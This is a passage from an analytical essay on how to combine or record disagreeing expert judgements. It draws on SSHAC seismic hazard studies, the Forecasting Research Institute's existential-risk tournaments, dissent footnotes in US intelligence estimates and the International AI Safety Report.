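In the worked example, the linear pool of the ten experts' estimates is 10.05% because the organiser happened to invite five from each camp. If the organiser had invited 30 sceptics and five worried experts, the risk would have been the same, but the linear pool would have been 2.9% and the safeguard would no longer have been worth 3 units.

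M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, discussed whether to combine experts' estimates in his 2014 paper on the use and abuse of expert elicitation. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he defines elicitation as seeking carefully reasoned judgements from experts about an uncertain quantity, and warns against treating it as a low-cost substitute for doing the science. When experts hold different causal models, he prefers to carry each expert's judgement through the analysis separately and see whether the conclusion changes. In the worked example, both camps would buy a safeguard that cost 0.05 units and neither would buy one that cost 25. Their disagreement affects the decision only if the price is between 0.1 and 20 units.

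Separate analyses also avoid the errors caused by averaging too early. The earlier calculation for ten releases gave 65% when the averaging came first and 45% when it came last. An average can also be useless for choosing a safeguard. The 16% figure doesn't help the developer, because the choice depends on why amateurs fail. If they lack hands-on practice, controlling access to laboratories may help most. If they fail because nobody tells them what went wrong, stopping the chatbot from answering troubleshooting questions may be better.

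The main argument for combining experts' estimates is that someone will do it anyway. If the analyst doesn't weigh the competing views, a board that knows less biology will have to, probably by instinct. Keith's objection to counting heads also applies more to equal weighting than to pooling in general, since Cooke's method doesn't give a view extra weight for having more supporters. Some disagreement also comes from bias, which averaging can reduce. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* notes that experts may differ partly because some are systematically optimistic and others pessimistic.

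These replies work well when experts share a causal model and disagree about a quantity in it. They are weaker for the two camps in the worked example. The board must act, but if it knows about the split, it can also commission the test, delay the release or look for a cheaper safeguard that both camps would accept. Performance weights help only if the rival models predict different answers to the seed questions.

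### The SSHAC method for earthquake hazard

The US nuclear industry faced this problem in the 1980s, when engineers needed hazard curves for power plants east of the Rocky Mountains. A hazard curve shows the probability that shaking at a site will exceed each level in a year. Large earthquakes are rare in that region, so experts could legitimately interpret the limited evidence differently.

Two major studies tried to include this disagreement. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), questioned experts individually about earthquake sources and ground motion for 69 plant sites. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, put its earthquake-source experts into teams and used a weighted combination of models for ground motion. Budnitz and colleagues recount that the two studies' mean hazard curves differed significantly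 at most sites, although their medians were much closer. The gap between the means caused considerable alarm because the results mattered for policy.

A single high estimate can move a mean far more than a median. Suppose nine experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and one puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is still 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 9,200, and the one high estimate accounts for 92% of it. Budnitz and colleagues warn that equal weights had let one outlying expert dominate the panel's result in some studies, and that even that expert might not consider the result representative. They don't claim that this explains the whole difference between the Livermore and industry studies, for which nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation.

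In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and the industry institute set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, or SSHAC. Some sponsors and participants wanted it to resolve the conflict between the two studies. The committee concluded that such differences came mainly from how analysts had used experts, and less from the earth science, so it wrote a procedure for future studies instead.

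Its report separates four things that people might mean by consensus:

1. All the experts accept the same value or model.
2. All accept the same probability distribution for it.
3. All agree that a combined distribution represents their panel.
4. All agree that a combined distribution represents the wider scientific community.

SSHAC aims for the fourth, which experts can accept while continuing to disagree about the science. In its ground-motion workshops, the experts disagreed about which model they would use if they could choose only one, but when they assigned weights across the full range of models, their answers were very similar.

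The procedure gives experts different jobs at different times. An expert acting as a proponent defends one theory, while one acting as an evaluator weighs all of them, including their own. In the most demanding version, a technical facilitator/integrator, usually a team of two or three people, runs the debates and is responsible for the combined result. Each expert remains responsible for their own written interpretation, so the documentation still includes the individual views.

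SSHAC prefers equal weights if the experts are equally credible, depend on one another's data to a similar degree, and are a fair sample of the informed community. Suppose four of five experts spread their weight across several models, and the fifth insists on one. If a larger panel would add four more people like the first four and nobody like the fifth, the fifth expert's fair share is one ninth. Equal weights on the panel of five would give that expert one fifth, so the integrator may reduce the expert's weight.

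The NRC's current guidance, the 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, describes the goal as the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range covers its upper and lower limits. According to an NRC glossary, the original SSHAC goal referred to the views of the informed technical community. Under the newer wording, the test is whether an interpretation survives scrutiny, so a team should not drop a minority view merely because few people hold it. It also shouldn't give an indefensible view a small weight just to look inclusive.

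US nuclear plants used the guidance's Level 3 process to reassess their hazards after the Fukushima disaster. At the first workshop, participants identify the available data. At the second, proponents debate rival models. The integration team then builds its own model, and participants examine its preliminary results at a third workshop. The model is usually a logic tree with weighted branches that represent alternative theories. The team must give technical reasons for the weights and for excluding any model the technical community has proposed. A peer-review panel follows the work throughout and must confirm at the end that the team considered the relevant evidence.

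In the AI developer's case, Rao and Lindholm would present the trial they watched, the other eight would challenge it, and then all ten would weigh both accounts of why amateurs fail. The group might give the coaching theory 30% of the weight. The developer could still compute one probability from the tree, and readers could see how much of that probability came from the disputed branch.

The NRC admits that no quantitative test can prove that a SSHAC team has captured the right range, so confidence in the result depends on the process and the reviewers' endorsement. A team could follow every step and still leave out the theory that turns out to be true. The National Academies, whose panel reviewed the original report, called the full procedure costly and expected it to be used almost entirely at major critical facilities. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months would probably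 need a faster version.

### Whether discussion closes the gap on AI

The choice of pooling formula would matter less if experts converged after a long discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether they do in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in relevant fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The others were superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, though mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. The organisers paid participants for accuracy and for persuading others.

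The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for 2100:

| Group | Catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

Measured in percentage points, the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This suggests that something more general, such as how dangerous they think the world is, influenced their estimates beyond their reading of the evidence on AI.

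*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. Participants who commented on the announcement gave some mundane reasons. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, and that their dozen or so teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

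Keith's objection also applies to the panel's make-up. According to the same discussion, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that takes extinction risks unusually seriously. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and one commenter suggested that the experts who joined were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. A government can't learn what AI experts in general think from this sample's median. The confidence intervals around the median don't correct for who took part, because they describe how precisely the sample estimates the group's median.

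The institute's next project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, addressed some of these complaints. It brought together the 22 worried and sceptical participants discussed earlier. All of the worried participants were domain experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group. The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the disagreement persisted because participants were poorly qualified, hadn't engaged or had misunderstood each other.

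The Forecasting Research Institute reports that neither camp changed its views much. The camps' final medians were 20% and 0.12%. Averaging these probabilities gives about 10%, while averaging their log odds gives 1.7%, so the choice of formula could determine whether a safeguard is worth buying.

The search for cruxes also shows how hard it would be to run the decisive test in the worked example. The institute expected one of its top cruxes to close 5% of the gap, which is only about one percentage point. A developer shouldn't expect one evaluation to settle which camp is right, though several weak tests together might be worth running.

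Discussion might go better if it aimed to describe the range of informed opinion. The tournament rewarded people for acting as what SSHAC calls proponents, but it also asked them to predict one another's forecasts, which is closer to that aim. The participants who predicted best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The institute is testing whether skill at these predictions is an early sign of long-term accuracy, so it is too soon to give their forecasts extra weight.

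The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well overall. Performance weighting based on that result would therefore barely favour either group. However, the questions covered several subjects, and the overall tie could hide a difference in accuracy on AI. The questions also concerned events within three years, whereas the dispute is about 2100. The institute plans to compare accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050, which should eventually show whether good short-term forecasters are also good at forecasting further ahead.

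## The case for named dissents: US National Intelligence Estimates

A pooled estimate doesn't show who held which view, but US intelligence agencies have recorded this since 1950 in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). NIEs deal with large questions, such as how many missiles a rival will build or whether a foreign government is seeking nuclear weapons. One official is responsible for the text of each NIE, and any agency that rejects one of its judgements may say so in print, under its own name.

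Carlin, in *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote*, uses an invented country to illustrate a dissent. In the main text, the agencies judge that Posiland has developed a long-range missile and is about to deploy it. In a footnote, the director of another agency replies that there is no evidence that Posiland intends to produce such missiles or is able to. A reader can see which agency objects and to which claim, and can call its director to ask why. If the objector is the Department of Energy and the subject is centrifuges for enriching uranium, the reader may decide that its engineers know more than all the other agencies combined, whereas an equal-weight average would count the department's view the same as any other agency's.

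Named dissents also help the people who write the main text. Sherman Kent, who chaired the Board of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, explains why in "The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate", an essay in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994). He argues that if every controversial estimate had needed a compromise that all the agencies could accept, the result would have been platitudes. If the Director had forced his text on them, they would have rebelled, and joint intelligence would have broken down. The right to dissent let the Director publish a reasonably clear judgement and keep the agencies' cooperation. An agency chief whose dissent appeared in a footnote also had less reason to complain of unfair treatment or to take his own version privately to his superiors.

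In the invented AI case, the eight would not have to soften their sentence to win over Rao and Lindholm.

### Who owns the text

The arrangement took its lasting form at a meeting on 20 October 1950. Ford (1993) recounts in *Estimative Intelligence* that US intelligence had failed that June to warn clearly that North Korea was about to invade the South. President Truman then appointed General Walter Bedell Smith as Director of Central Intelligence, a post that involved running the CIA and producing intelligence for the whole government. At his first full meeting with the heads of the other agencies, sitting as the Intelligence Advisory Committee, Smith read out a memorandum on who was responsible for estimates.

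His deputy's draft had given that responsibility to the agencies together. The CIA's lawyer pointed out that it belonged to the Director alone, so the version Smith read based approval on the agency heads' "collective judgment" instead of their collective responsibility. The agency heads could argue with the Director and dissent, but they couldn't outvote him.

Agencies had the right to dissent before the meeting. A February 1946 directive required the CIA's predecessor to note any substantial dissent by a participating agency. In December 1947 the National Security Council ruled that national intelligence must carry either the agencies' official concurrence or "an agreed statement of substantial dissent". Later versions dropped the word "agreed", so a dissenter no longer needed anyone's consent to the wording.

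Agency representatives tested the new rule early on. When several of them shared a view that differed from the Board's, they sometimes argued that the majority view belonged in the text and the Board's in a footnote. The Board refused. Smith told the committee that he would, if necessary, publish an estimate from which every member dissented, though he did not want to.

His successor, Allen Dulles, came close in February 1956, with an estimate of how Arab states would react if the United States sent arms to Israel. The Board and all the agencies expected strong and united opposition. Dulles thought there was an even chance of avoiding the worst consequences if the shipment was moderate and largely defensive. He couldn't dissent from his own paper, and he didn't want to put everyone else's view in a footnote. He therefore gave the majority view one paragraph of the text and his own the next,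 and labelled each to show whose view it was.

The main text of an estimate gives the Director's position, which may not be the majority view because the agencies don't vote on it. Readers have to look at the dissents to see how much support that position has.

### How a dissent gets onto the page

In Kent's time, an estimate began with a request, often from the staff of the National Security Council. Once the agency heads had authorised the work, the Office of National Estimates wrote terms of reference, which set the scope and listed the questions, including some that nobody yet had the facts to answer. The agencies' researchers sent written contributions, which the office's staff turned into a draft. The Board, a panel of senior officers with no administrative duties, then revised the draft.

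The agencies' representatives then met the Board and went through the draft paragraph by paragraph. Most dissents began at this stage. Good representatives arrived with replacements written in for the sentences they disliked, and many minor objections were settled by changing the wording. If an objection concerned the substance of the paper and the chair would not accept it, the chair had to identify the exact difference and get the objector to state it as a dissent. This took some effort because representatives very much wanted to avoid a footnote. The representative entered a reservation, and the head of the agency decided whether to make it a formal dissent at the final meeting with the Director.

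An ordinary estimate took six to eight weeks, and a major paper on Soviet forces could take six to eight months. The fastest was written during the Suez crisis of 1956, when one officer drafted it in about half an hour and the agency heads cleared it around midnight. Kent warns that hurried papers suffered partly because nobody had time to identify disagreements and state the dissents clearly. An AI developer that gives its reviewers only a few days before a launch would have the same problem.

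The dissenter wrote the footnote, which could be almost any length. One Director said that it could contain the Lord's Prayer if the dissenter wanted. Custom imposed a few limits. When one dissenter wanted several hundred words repeated beside the conclusions at the front, the chairman persuaded him to put a short version there and refer readers to the full one. Dissenters were also not supposed to attack the sanity or morals of supporters of the text. Dulles told one dissenter that he would have to answer such a footnote with one of his own, and that they had better stop before they started.

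Custom also discouraged dissenters from mentioning that one of their earlier dissents had since become the accepted view. This kept the tone civil, but it withheld information about how a dissenter's last few dissents had turned out, which would help readers decide whether to believe the new one.

The right to dissent did not fully protect the text from dilution. Kent admits that by the time a chairman had isolated a real dissenter, he had usually softened some crisp sentences to satisfy others who nearly agreed. According to Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* (2022), a history of the estimates on Soviet nuclear forces, the Office of National Estimates usually pushed for consensus because it thought this served policymakers best, and it used footnotes for views it couldn't reconcile. Decades later John McLaughlin, then deputy head of the CIA, told the 9/11 Commission's staff that negotiation still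 watered down judgements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011).

The institutions have changed more than the procedure. The Office of National Estimates closed in 1973. A Director of National Intelligence has been responsible for estimates since Congress reorganised the agencies in 2004. The National Intelligence Council produces them. It still circulates terms of reference, has analysts write a draft, coordinates the draft with the agencies and submits it to the agency heads. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the conclusions still represent the Director's official position.

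### Why the objector is an agency

An NIE attributes a dissent to an office. The footnote begins with something like "The Director of Naval Intelligence believes" and doesn't name the analysts who did the work. This spares a junior analyst from contradicting such an authoritative document under their own name. It also gives readers an office to ask about the dissent years later, when the analyst may have moved on.

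However, an agency's position is not always what its experts believe. Kent describes representatives who argued for the view of another part of their organisation, such as a political desk at the State Department, though they had little sympathy for it themselves. Disagreement within an agency can also go unrecorded, because if four analysts accept a judgement and two reject it, the agency will probably concur.

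Under this rule, Rao and Lindholm could not just sign their objection. One of them would have to persuade a department head, perhaps the head of the biosecurity team, to adopt it. Rao would be safer from blame, but a department head who wanted the model released on time could keep her view out of the assessment.

### What the law and Directive 203 require

The U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* section requires the Council to produce estimates "including alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community". The Congressional Research Service quotes another version, which required the Council to include such views only when it considered them appropriate. The current section, which Congress added in 2004, has no such condition. It also doesn't require the Council to print the reasons for a view, put them in any particular place or name the agency that holds the view,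 so naming is mostly a matter of custom.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), covers a much wider range of analysis than NIEs. Under its seventh tradecraft standard, analysts should fully consider significant differences in judgement, such as those between two agencies, and bring them to customers' attention. Its fourth standard calls for analysis of alternatives, meaning other plausible explanations or outcomes. Analysts can meet the fourth standard by exploring a hypothesis that none of them believes, as a devil's advocate would, whereas a dissent comes from a body that believes it and has to defend it.

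Directive 203 also addresses disagreements that nobody has noticed. In an estimate of March 1951, the Board called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Kent and a colleague asked the Board's members what odds they had meant, the answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. Nobody had dissented, because they had all agreed on the words. Kent spent years trying to tie such words to numbers, over the objections of colleagues he called the poets. Directive 203 defines "likely" as 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. The IPCC gives the same words different ranges, so officials who read both kinds of report have to remember which scale applies.

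Analysts also must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, since readers confuse the two. According to the National Intelligence University, the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring evaluations of how well analysts express uncertainty, and the first version of Directive 203 put this into the agencies' rules in 2007. Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026) traces many of these reforms to experiments in the 1970s. The agencies had let many of them lapse and had to rediscover them, so the present rules may not last by themselves.

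### Dissents that suit a budget

Some dissents closely matched what the dissenter wanted Congress to fund. In the late 1950s the Board expected the Soviet Union to expand its heavy jet bomber force only modestly. The US Air Force dissented and predicted a considerable expansion. Kent found it hard to separate this view from the Air Force's wish for a large fleet of B-52 bombers. When the Air Force sought research money for a nuclear-powered aircraft, it dissented from any comment that the Soviets were unenthusiastic about a similar project.

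Other dissents defended a service's reputation. According to the US Navy's own figures during the Vietnam War, nothing got through its blockade of the South Vietnamese coast. The Navy objected to any suggestion that North Vietnam could send supplies south in small boats, although large quantities of supplies kept turning up near the sea. The State Department's intelligence bureau had to consult the department's policy desks, and its representatives sometimes came to meetings to defend a policy.

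Kent was not a neutral judge of these dissents, since he ran the board whose text they disputed. His board also made serious mistakes. In September 1962 it concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba, shortly before American aircraft photographed them there. Kent concedes that Army officers who defended Army doctrine sincerely believed the nation's safety depended on it. A dissenter with a motive can still be right, so the reader has to consider the evidence as well as the motive.

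The main text could also support one side in a budget dispute. Pulcini describes a December 1967 meeting at which Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, used the estimates to argue that existing US forces were adequate. He opposed a new bomber that the military chiefs wanted. The following year, the estimators concluded that a new Soviet missile, the SS-9, could not carry several separately aimed warheads. The military chiefs and the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed, and the answer affected the case for building a missile defence system.

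Naming the dissenting agency at least lets readers allow for its interests. A reader who sees "The Air Force expects a much larger bomber force" knows to ask what the Air Force is trying to buy, but wouldn't know to ask if the estimate attributed the view to "some analysts".

One attempt to deal with service interests was the creation of the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1961, which was meant to give the Pentagon a single intelligence body. The Army, Navy and Air Force intelligence chiefs later lost their seats on the board that approved estimates, but kept the right to attend and dissent. Kent was glad they kept this right because he had feared depending on one source of military analysis. He thought the services' different readings of the evidence had often improved the estimates, and he was willing to accept some self-serving footnotes in return.

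More recent reforms deal with the analysis itself. Directive 203 forbids analysts to shape an assessment to favour a policy, and provides for an ombuds to look into complaints of bias. The Congressional Research Service reports that agency heads must also submit formal assessments of the credibility of the sources behind an NIE's critical judgements. An agency can still want a particular answer, but these requirements make it harder to support that answer with one bad source.

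### Agencies that wait for someone else to object

Carlin, who headed the Northeast Asia division of the State Department's intelligence bureau from 1989 to 2002, worried more about dissents that never appeared. An agency that objects "takes" a footnote, and others may "join" it. According to Carlin, colleagues regard taking a footnote as bad manners. Analysts often say they are willing to take one, but their superiors lose their nerve. So some agencies keep quiet and hope the State Department will object for them.

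This makes it hard to tell from the footnotes how many agencies disagree. If the State Department dissents alone, the reader can't tell whether every other agency rejected its view or three of them privately shared it. An agency that objects often can also start to look whiny, which makes its next objection easier to ignore. Carlin hints at another trick, which is to change the main text shortly before the final meeting so that a footnote no longer seems to respond to anything. The footnote then has to be removed, even though the dispute hasn't been resolved.

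Analysts can go to the ombuds confidentially when their own agency's complaints procedure has failed them or might expose them. Standard seven requires analysts to report significant differences. But neither can make an agency head dissent. A more direct solution is to ask every agency for its position, so that none can stay silent.

The agencies did something close to this on the origin of COVID-19. A summary they published in August 2021 gave the number of agencies on each side and their confidence levels, but apart from the National Intelligence Council it named none of them. In June 2023 the Director's office named some of the agencies in a declassified report. The CIA, which had been undecided, announced a judgement in January 2025. That left the public positions as follows:

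| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural exposure to an infected animal | Low |
| FBI | Laboratory-associated incident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory-associated incident | Low (according to press reports) |
| CIA | Research-related | Low |
| One unnamed agency | Undecided | None given |

Five bodies favour a natural origin and three a laboratory or research-related one, but seven of those eight hold their view with low confidence, so the count is weak evidence for either origin. The table is more useful for tracking changes. Readers could see that the CIA had changed its position, and press reports attributed the change to a reassessment of existing intelligence. If the agencies had published only a pooled probability, a small rise would have looked the same whether it came from new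 evidence or from one agency reconsidering the evidence it already had.

The public record is weakest on the agencies' reasons. The 2023 report stated that the FBI and the Department of Energy had reached their conclusions for different reasons, but did not say what those reasons were. The two arguments may be stronger together than either is alone if they are independent, but the apparent agreement is worth less if each agency rejects the other's argument. The public can't tell which is the case, though officials with access to the classified material may be able to.

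### Dissents that readers never reach

A policymaker in a hurry reads the conclusions at the front of an estimate and misses a dissent in a footnote deep in the text. Kent saw a similar risk for the notes in his own essay, and his preface thanks his typist for putting them at the foot of each page and not at the end, "where few readers would bother to look".

The best-known example is the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, which the agencies produced in about four weeks at the request of senators who would soon vote on going to war. Most agencies judged that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed and found no compelling case that Iraq had an integrated programme to acquire nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy also doubted that the tubes were for enrichment, though it accepted that Iraq had restarted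 its nuclear programme. The summary included both objections, but much of the technical argument appeared later in the document. The *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary.

The State Department's bureau had also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious. That remark appeared in a box about the tubes, some 60 pages from the passage on uranium. The public version of the estimate replaced the named dissents with a statement that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. Readers of that version could not tell that the doubters included the department that employed the government's centrifuge experts.

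In 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction recommended flagging disagreements clearly. Carlin was sceptical because the idea had come up before and had rarely worked. Part of the difficulty was that many footnotes have room only to reject the main judgement, when they should also explain why it is wrong and what is true instead. The move into the main text helps, because a dissent there can have a full paragraph next to the claim it disputes.

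In the 2007 estimate on Iran, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. In the published key judgements, the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council added that they had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme. This qualification appeared within a few lines of the claim and was precise, because the two bodies accepted the evidence of a halt and disagreed only about its extent.

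### The Venezuela memorandum and the system in 2026

An assessment from April 2025 put the system under political pressure. The previous month, President Trump had invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, on the ground that Venezuela's government was directing the gang. In a memorandum dated 7 April, shorter and less formal than an NIE, the National Intelligence Council judged that the Venezuelan government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States.

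According to the redacted version released in May 2025, FBI analysts agreed with the main judgement but thought that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate to the United States and used them as proxies there and in several South American countries. This record of partial agreement is more informative than a simple yes or no, because it shows that even the agency most inclined to see official involvement did not endorse the claim that the government was directing the gang.

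That May, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the Council's acting chair and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics saw the dismissals as punishment for the memorandum. The *New York Times* reported that one of her senior aides had earlier asked for a rewrite so that nobody could use the assessment against her or the president.

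The formal rules stayed in place after the episode. The U.S. Code, as printed in April 2026, still requires estimates to include alternative views. ODNI has amended Directive 203 to make the ombuds report directly to a deputy director and to require annual training for analysts, but it kept the standards on disagreement and alternatives. However, the section of the Code that requires alternative views also lets the Director dismiss the Council's members at will. The right to dissent therefore protects an agency that disagrees with an estimate much more than it protects the people who write the estimate when their superiors dislike it.

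## The case for describing where experts diverge: the International AI Safety Report

A named dissent needs a main judgement to object to, and on many questions about AI there is no judgement that the field would accept. Experts disagree about whether AI systems will improve slowly or extremely fast, and about whether people could lose control of them. On such questions, the International AI Safety Report usually sets out the competing views and the reasons for them without choosing between them.

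Governments at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support the Report. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared in May 2024 with 75 contributors. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96, and the February 2026 edition had more than 100. All three cover general-purpose AI (AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks), and none recommends policies.

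### Why description suits a young science

Forcing experts to agree could mislead readers when a field is this unsettled. According to the interim edition, some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. If the two groups had to agree on one sentence, they might settle on "progress will probably continue at a moderate pace". Neither group expects moderate progress, but a minister who read the sentence would plan for it. A pooled probability would mislead in the same way, and it would also look more precise than it was, because researchers had no agreed method for estimating the chance of losing control of AI.

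Describing a disagreement can also help governments work out what to investigate. If experts disagree because some think larger training runs will fix the weaknesses of current systems and others don't, a government can check whether the next generation of models still has those weaknesses. Bengio makes this argument in his foreword to the interim edition. He hopes that dissecting disagreements will inform policy and prompt the research needed to settle them.

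People who would not endorse the same conclusion can still accept the same description of their disagreement. The panel that advised on the first two editions included nominees from both China and the United States. Unlike governments at the IPCC, it didn't have to approve a summary line by line, and the interim edition was ready six months after the summit. Even six months may be slow for AI. Work on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced such strong test results for a new model, o3, that Bengio added a note about them at the front.

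Describing a disagreement also lets writers state what experts agree on. According to the interim edition, people who disagreed about future AI systems broadly agreed that the systems of 2024 posed no significant risk of loss of control. In the invented case, a good description would state that all ten reviewers accept the test scores but disagree about why amateurs fail, and that a laboratory trial could help show who is right.

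### What the 2024 rules require

The UK government, which provided the secretariat, published the Report's rules in February 2024 as the principles and procedures for the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Under paragraph 8, the writers should state clearly where experts agree, and acknowledge where and why the wider expert community disagrees. They aren't asked to say who holds each view or how many people do.

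Disagreement within the project has its own procedure. It applies to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations:

1. The Chair and the secretariat try to reach consensus among the panel's members (paragraph 31).
2. If the panel's meetings don't produce consensus, the Chair decides the substance (paragraph 32).
3. The panel's members see a near-final version. Any who still disagree can ask for their view to appear in a footnote or an appendix (paragraph 33).

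The Chair can overrule the panel, much as the US Director of Central Intelligence could overrule the agencies. But an intelligence estimate at least gave the Director's own position, whereas the first two editions of the Report carry a disclaimer that they do not represent the views of the Chair, any other individual contributor or any government. Although readers know who is responsible for the text, they cannot tell whether anyone believes all of it.

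Paragraph 33 also gives the right to dissent to the wrong people, or at least to too few. Nominees have it, but the researchers who write the chapters and the senior advisers who comment on them do not. In 2025 the senior advisers included Stuart Russell, who has long warned that people could lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of such warnings. Many readers would like to know which passages each of them rejected, but the rules gave neither a right to put their objections on record.

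Paragraph 15 limits the dissent procedure to the first two publications, the interim edition and the 2025 edition, and paragraph 14 calls for a review of the rules before any further reports. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues say that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the writers considered comments from all reviewers and used them where appropriate. Their account doesn't mention any right to add a differing view.

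### The dissents of May 2024

The interim edition has a page headed "Differing views" just before its glossary. Both entries come from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, Ireland's nominee.

In the first, Seoighe objects that the general tone is too negative. He accepts that the report describes the future of AI as open, but fears that its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever people do, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the report. In the second, he asks for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and which regulatory approaches could reduce the risks. He also wants them to cover human rights assessments carried out before developers build and deploy AI systems, and calls their absence a significant omission.

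Neither entry disputes a claim about what AI can do or how likely a harm is. That makes sense, because someone who considers loss of control implausible can accept the statement that some experts consider it implausible. When a text mostly describes disagreements, people are more likely to object to its tone, its scope or the space it gives each side. These objections are harder for a reader to check. Tuvalu's footnote in an IPCC report cited a page that contradicted the summary, whereas Seoighe's first entry doesn't identify a sentence he would change.

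The page includes no reply to him. The 2025 edition does seem to address his first point, whether or not he prompted the change. One of its key findings begins "AI does not happen to us" and warns that uncertainty can evoke fatalism. The introductory pages add that AI helps people and organisations to be more effective most of the time, in most applications.

His second request was less successful. The 2025 edition mentions human rights in places, including the right to work in its chapter on jobs, but the 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as topics, and leaves broader concerns such as human rights to other assessments.

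Seoighe was still on the panel in 2025, but the contents lists of the 2025 and 2026 editions show no page of differing views. In the 2025 chapters on the pace of progress and on loss of control, the only footnote refers readers to Bengio's note about o3. Perhaps panel members were satisfied in 2025, or perhaps they didn't think an entry at the back was worth the trouble. If the Report stated that every member had been offered the chance to dissent and none had taken it, readers could tell which.

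### How the account of AI progress changed

The interim edition describes the two camps most clearly. One group of researchers pointed to years of steady gains from scaling, or training models with more computing power and data. They thought more scaling, perhaps with moderate new ideas, could produce AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Sceptics replied that current systems lack common sense, causal reasoning and a flexible model of the world, and that scaling alone won't provide them. If AI needs a conceptual breakthrough, progress could take many years. The two sides also disagreed about whether developers could keep finding enough data, chips, electricity and money.

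The January 2025 edition includes evidence on that last question. Bengio reports that the computing power used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year and could probably keep growing at that rate until 2030, when the largest training runs would use about 10,000 times as much as those of 2023. The camps still disagreed about what this growth would achieve. Those who believed in scaling could cite a test of mathematical problem-solving on which the best score rose from about 5% to 94.8% in three years, while sceptics could cite cases in which models had seen the test answers during training. The edition concludes that expert opinion and the evidence are compatible with slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress.

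A reader might object that this rules out almost nothing. It does tell a government not to rely on a single forecast, but a much shorter document could do the same. The 2025 account is better where it splits a large dispute into a question researchers had mostly answered and one they hadn't.

Bengio goes further in his own note on o3, writing that the model had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He takes the results as evidence that progress may stay fast or even accelerate. Because the note is signed, readers learn what a particular expert expected, that he was wrong and how he changed his mind, though no signed note from a sceptic appears beside it.

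The 2026 edition relies more on scenarios. According to its executive summary, progress by 2030 could slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. A later chapter presents four OECD scenarios, and the edition also uses forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. The introduction adds that most experts expect AI to continue to improve. "Most" roughly indicates how many experts agree, but only on whether AI will improve, which is a much easier question than how fast.

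Scenarios help officials plan, because they can ask what each one would mean for a hospital or a power grid. But scenarios also make disagreement look like shared uncertainty, because readers of the summary don't learn that some experts confidently expect one of the three.

### How the account of loss of control changed

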